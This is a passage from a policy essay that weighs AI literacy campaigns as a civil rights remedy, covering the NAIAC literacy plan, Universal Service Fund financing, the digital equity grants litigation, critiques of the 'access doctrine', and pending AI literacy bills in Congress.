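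Gonzales's defenders reasonably reply that audits and enforcement seldom start by themselves. Someone has to complain, sue or press a politician, and nobody does that about a system they have never heard of. Louis's lawsuit is an example. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that she tried to appeal her rejection and learned that the management company did not accept appeals. She then sued, and the case grew to cover more than 400 Black and Hispanic tenants. Most of them presumably never learned how SafeRent's scores worked, but they benefited because she sued.

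Political pressure also depends on people noticing the technology. In *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026), the Princeton scholar Ruha Benjamin said she had read that communities had stopped or delayed two out of every three data centers they challenged. She thinks data centers attract opposition partly because they are a physical sign of wider fears about technology. A tenant-screening score isn't visible in the same way, so somebody has to tell people it exists before they can object to it. AIandYou could do that.

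This reply shows that literacy can support enforcement, but it doesn't show that Louis needed a course on AI. She knew that a screening service had scored her because the company told her. The service's 11-page report didn't explain how it had arrived at 324, and general knowledge of AI would not have filled that gap. A legal duty to explain such decisions would have helped her more. NFHA's president, Rice (2024), told Congress that the alliance advocates a consumer right to explanations of automated decisions. Gonzales is sympathetic to the idea. Rice was the first guest on her podcast, and according to NFHA's *Conversation with Lisa Rice* (2021), they discussed the need for transparency in AI tools.

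People also need somewhere to take their complaints. Local nonprofits handle most housing discrimination complaints in the United States, and NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints that these groups and the Justice Department processed in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The Trump administration had tried repeatedly to cut the groups' funding, and most had to reduce their services, so the drop does not mean that discrimination became rarer. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked a HUD plan that would have defunded more than 100 of the groups, according to *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026). For a renter who suspects bias, the survival of the local group probably matters more than anything she could learn about algorithms.

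The CFPB's rule may also weaken the audits that critics prefer. Lenders hire firms like BLDS and SolasAI, both plaintiffs alongside NFHA, to test for violations of fair-lending laws. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* notes that the rule affects such firms. The firms have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable because a lender that no longer faces federal liability for unintended effects has less reason to pay someone to look for them.

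So public pressure matters more now than it did when Gonzales recorded the episode, and a better-informed public might supply it. Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS made this case on Pod for the Cause, calling for investment in the skills of historically underfunded communities so that they could have a real say in how AI tools are designed and regulated. But informed objections may not change the outcome. Most of the people who submitted the 64,500 comments on the credit rule knew enough to object, and the bureau went ahead anyway.

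### Would more diverse developers reduce bias?

Gonzales's other remedy is to bring more diverse people into AI. The World Economic Forum blueprint she co-wrote in 2022 calls for inclusion throughout the development and use of AI systems, which covers much more than hiring programmers. She has also discussed diversity in the field with several podcast guests, including Rice.

The best direct test is discouraging about reducing bias through diverse hiring alone. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, had about 400 AI engineers build algorithms to predict people's math performance, and randomly varied the training data, incentives and advice the engineers received. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms than their colleagues. But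 engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate. This supports having mixed teams even if no member is less biased than the others.

Diversity may matter more for deciding what to test. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, found as a student that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies could have run the same test, and their customers had no easy way to know about the gap until outside researchers measured it.

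Developers of a credit model get no such personal warning. A Latina engineer at the invented lender could read every line of code without finding the ratio of 0.75, because someone has to sort the decisions by group and count them to see it. She might be more likely than her colleagues to ask for that count, but her employer would still have to let her run it and then act on the result.

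## The proposal for a national AI literacy campaign

In November 2023, members of NAIAC, the advisory committee on which Gonzales served, proposed a national campaign to teach Americans about AI. Their plan, *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America*, is the most detailed policy program connected with her argument. It doesn't name the members who drafted it, but Gonzales's biography credits her as a co-author and dates the work to 2024.

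By the summer of 2026, Congress had not passed any of the main bills to carry out parts of the plan. President Trump had also shut down the federal grant program that the drafters chose as a model, and a judge had ruled that it could reopen only if it stopped giving priority by race.

### What the drafters proposed

The plan has four recommendations:

1. Run a national campaign that gives priority to underrepresented communities, adults whose jobs AI is most likely to displace, college students and the workforce.
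2. Model it on the Biden administration's digital equity effort, with companies, federal agencies and nonprofits sharing the work and a new AI Literacy Fund helping to pay for it.
3. Add AI to formal education, from schools to universities, and to the training that doctors, social workers and lawyers need for their licenses. Unions would ask for AI training when they negotiate contracts.
4. Support informal learning through libraries, museums, broadcasters, social media and community groups.

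The priority list is too long to give much guidance. It includes the whole workforce, so it leaves out few adults besides retirees. An official with a limited budget would still have to choose between, for example, university students and laid-off receptionists.

The drafters defined AI literacy much as Gonzales does, but they also wanted the campaign to teach specific skills for using AI tools, which is a higher standard than hers. They noted that about a fifth of American households had no internet at home, so they asked for offline teaching as well as online material.

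They also hoped that literacy would ease people's anxiety about AI, and cited research linking a better understanding of AI to a more positive attitude toward it. Later studies by Tully and colleagues mostly suggest the opposite. A campaign that tries to improve people's opinion of AI is also uncomfortably close to advertising, especially if AI companies pay for it.

The drafters offered some protection against this by proposing that companies fund training that wasn't specific to any product. They complained that existing digital literacy programs often taught the sponsor's own tools. Trainers could still give small business owners practical demonstrations of several competing tools. But companies would make these commitments voluntarily, and the plan gives nobody the power to enforce them.

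Before writing the plan, the committee held briefings in June 2023 with leaders of marginalized communities. Representatives of disabled people and LGBTQ+ groups asked for guidance on how to tell whether an AI system had made a decision about them, particularly a discriminatory one. The committee listed this need among its main takeaways, but none of its four recommendations meets it. A public campaign alone couldn't meet it, because a lender or landlord would first have to disclose that it had used an AI system.

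People at the briefings also wanted trusted local groups to do the teaching, and the plan would direct federal grants to qualified nonprofits. AIandYou is the kind of group that could apply, so Gonzales has a stake in the proposal as well as experience with the work.

It is unclear how fully the committee supported the plan. The plan is labeled as recommendations on its title page, but according to a disclaimer near the end, its contents are not formal recommendations and do not represent the full committee's views. However, in a later summary of its work, NAIAC listed AI literacy among the subjects of its recommendation reports and memos. It is safest to treat the plan as the view of the members who drafted it.

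The committee took a collective position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement from that October, says that arguments about this risk should not detract from dealing with AI's existing risks or crowd out discussion of its opportunities. This fits Gonzales's emphasis on present harms and benefits, but the statement names no individual members, so it is not evidence of her own view.

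### Would the Universal Service Fund work as a model?

The drafters wanted to model the AI Literacy Fund on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to raise the money from telecommunications companies rather than from the ordinary federal budget. Each company pays a percentage of its revenue from interstate and international service. Companies typically pass the cost on to their customers as a surcharge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025).

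The fund paid out $8.45 billion in 2025. According to an account of its annual report on longform.social, about $4.55 billion went to service in rural and hard-to-reach areas, $2.38 billion to internet access for schools and libraries, and $923 million to discounts for low-income households. Most of the rest went to rural health care providers. Only about 11 cents of each dollar went directly toward poor households' bills, and all four programs subsidize service rather than teach people to use it.

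The drafters first suggested that AI companies could contribute to their fund voluntarily. But the Universal Service Fund is dependable because companies have to pay into it. Their alternative was to ask Congress to raise the money, which would require passing a law. The Supreme Court made this option somewhat safer in June 2025, when it rejected a claim that the existing fund unconstitutionally gave Congress's taxing power to the FCC.

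A compulsory fund could also run into the same financial trouble as the existing Universal Service Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) reports that the rate companies pay rose from 17.9% of the relevant revenue in spring 2016 to 37.0% in spring 2026, while yearly spending stayed fairly stable. The rate reached 42.0% in the last quarter of 2026, according to USAC (2026), which administers the fund, and the FCC has proposed 48.3% for early 2027.

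The rate probably rose from 17.9% to 37.0% because the revenue on which companies pay shrank by about half. Raising $8 billion a year takes about $45 billion of revenue at the lower rate but only about $22 billion at the higher one. The revenue subject to a levy on chatbot subscriptions could also shrink if companies began to include chatbots in other products. And if companies passed the levy on to subscribers, those with low incomes would be paying for a campaign meant to help them.

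In a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Scherer and Kane (2025) argue that the Universal Service Fund spends too much on the wrong problems. They propose a smaller fund, paid for from general tax revenue, whose main program would be a $30 monthly voucher for low-income households. This would suit Gonzales's purposes better than the existing fund because the money would go to people who can't afford service.

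The gap in internet access has persisted despite decades of subsidies. KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* reports that in a 2025 Pew poll, 81% of White adults had broadband at home, compared with 71% of Black and 68% of Hispanic adults. This suggests that setting up a permanent fund won't be enough to close an AI divide. It doesn't prove that the subsidies failed, since the gap might have been wider without them, and most of the money went to rural networks, schools and libraries. A literacy fund's success would also be harder to measure, because counting internet connections is much easier than finding out what people have learned.

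### What happened to the digital equity grants

The Digital Equity Act of 2021 is closer to what Gonzales does, because it pays for teaching. Congress set aside $1.25 billion of the act's $2.75 billion for competitive grants. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance (NDIA), a nonprofit, was due to receive nearly $26 million for "digital navigators", community workers who teach people to use computers and the internet. It planned to share the money among more than a dozen groups, including the Cherokee Nation and El Centro Hispano in Arkansas.

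In May 2025, President Trump called the program racist and illegal, officials halted the grants, and NDIA sued. In July 2026, Judge John Bates ruled that a president can't cancel a law because he disagrees with its policy, but also that the act's priority for racial and ethnic minorities was unconstitutional. Route Fifty's *Judge reinstates digital equity grants* (2026) reports that Bates removed that priority and left the rest of the act in place.

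*NTIA 'On Track' for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the government told the court in October it was on track to open a new round of grants in December. NDIA has to apply again. Its lawsuit doesn't cover the separate grants to states, such as the $70 million that California was expecting.

The ruling matters for anyone who calls AI literacy a civil rights issue. Bates considered the racial gap in internet access worth closing, but held that the government can classify people by race only to remedy specific past discrimination, not to reduce a general inequality. The AI divide is also a general inequality, so a federal grant program that gave priority to communities of color to close it would probably face the same objection. This is one district judge's opinion, but he relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action in college admissions,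 so other judges may well agree.

Bates left seven priority groups in place, including people on low incomes, older people, rural residents and people with a language barrier. Many of the people Gonzales wants to reach belong to at least one of them. The income criterion also fits the evidence that people on low incomes still use chatbots less. The seven groups are less useful for identifying who is at risk of political deception. If propagandists choose their targets by ethnicity, as Gonzales expects, financially comfortable, English-speaking Latino voters are also at risk, but a program based on income or language would miss them.

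### Does this approach treat poverty as a lack of skills?

Daniel Greene, who studies technology and poverty policy, thinks the government misunderstood the digital divide from the start. *Discovering the Divide* (Greene, 2016) examines how the Clinton administration presented the problem. Its first report on unequal internet access, in 1995, described computers and modems as "the keys to the vault" of the information age. Greene objects that this leaves out why people were shut out. Since the 1970s, employers had automated or outsourced industrial jobs and wages had stagnated, while the government had cut relief for the poor and imprisoned many more people from poor communities.

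In his 2021 book, *The Promise of Access*, Greene calls this way of thinking the "access doctrine". Wolf's review of the book describes the doctrine as the belief that new technologies and technical skills can solve poverty by giving people a chance to catch up and compete. The doctrine makes each person responsible for using that chance. Greene did years of fieldwork around Washington, D.C., and found public libraries and charter schools reorganizing themselves around this belief. One result was friction over whether library patrons should use the computers for fun or only for things like job hunting.

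According to Greene, the Clinton administration presented unequal access as a threat to national competitiveness, defined it as a shortage of skills and tools, and proposed deregulation and partnerships with business. The NAIAC plan follows much of this pattern. Its drafters warned of damage to the economy and long-term global competitiveness, blamed a lack of understanding, and proposed a public-private partnership, but they did not ask for deregulation.

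Data & Society's *(404) Job Not Found* (2026) applies Greene's argument to AI training for Black workers in Atlanta. A career coach at a nonprofit that trains adults told the researcher, Anuli Akanegbu, that many people couldn't attend even free programs because they lacked childcare, transportation or internet access. If that is typical, a campaign with excellent lessons could still miss many of the people it is most meant to reach, and some of its money might be better spent on bus fares.

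People who teach digital skills have a practical answer to Greene, though they don't address him directly. Jamie Huber's organization in northwestern Ohio runs a navigator program for people who are unemployed, homeless or both. She told KFF Health News that these people have to go online to look for a home or a job. A person can lack both money and skills, and a class that helps only with skills is still worth having. Greene accepts that many workers were shut out of the new economy. His 2016 evidence consists of government documents, which show how officials thought about poverty but not whether the people they trained were better off.

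The disagreement depends largely on whether training adds to other help or replaces it. Greene's criticism is most convincing about the 1996 welfare law, which limited cash aid to poor families without adding programs to train them or create jobs. It is much less convincing about the package Galdámez and colleagues recommend, which combines training with financial support.

Gonzales's free videos don't take away anyone's benefits, and she doesn't promise that they will end poverty. But Huber's answer is weaker for AI than for the internet. Employers post jobs online, so a person who can't use the internet has trouble finding them, but most people can still look for work without a chatbot.

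### What Congress and the Trump administration did next

Representative Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill closest to Gonzales's priorities, the Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Inclusion Act (H.R. 3210), on May 6, 2025. It would have the National Science Foundation award grants for local AI literacy programs. That week he and the leaders of two other Democratic groups in Congress held a roundtable on AI that featured AIandYou, according to Harlem Community News' *Representative Adriano Espaillat Leads “AI” Leadership Roundtable on Equity, Access, and Opportunity*. The sponsors were evidently paying attention to AIandYou, but that doesn't show that it influenced the bill's text.

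The bill resembles the NAIAC plan. An earlier version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Inclusion Act* (2024), directed several agencies to look for existing grants that could also fund AI literacy, as the NAIAC drafters had suggested. It gave priority to communities of color, low-income people, rural areas, older people and people with disabilities. It also allowed grants to fund program evaluations but specified no amount. The 2025 bill keeps the priority for marginalized groups, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Inclusion Act* (2025), so its racial criterion would be open to challenge after the Bates ruling.

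H.R. 3210 was still in committee in August 2026. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Inclusion Act of 2025* (2025) lists three Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Representative Luz Rivas's bill, H.R. 6159, comes closest to the proposed national campaign. It would create a White House commission to write a national AI literacy strategy within a year, and allow the commission to run a public service campaign in several languages. According to the congress.wiki summary (2025), the bill specifies no new funding, and online materials might not reach rural and low-income communities without reliable internet. Rivas introduced the bill in November 2025, and it had made no progress by May 2026.

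The measures that have advanced are for students or workers in general. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young people. The order set up a White House task force and promoted AI teaching in schools, teacher training, and apprenticeships. The LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) would similarly support AI lessons and teacher training from kindergarten through high school. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) shows that the full committee had passed the bill by June 2026. Google and a technology trade association endorse it. The committee's summary does not mention giving priority to underserved students.

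For adults, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published an AI Literacy Framework in February. Girdley, in *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy*, lists its five subjects: how AI works, what it can do, how to direct it, how to check its output and how to use it responsibly. These are more practical than the basic understanding Gonzales proposes. The framework also advises trainers to give people hands-on experience and to cover whatever they need to learn before starting on AI. It is guidance and creates no new legal requirements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*.

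General programs can still reach underserved communities. The department sent its framework to community and tribal colleges, public job centers and Job Corps, which trains young people from low-income families. A school lesson reaches every child in the class, whether or not their parents have heard of AI. Voluntary courses for adults are more of a worry, because the people most likely to sign up already have an interest in AI and the time to attend. Without extra money for outreach, translation and childcare, these courses could easily widen the gap Gonzales wants to close.
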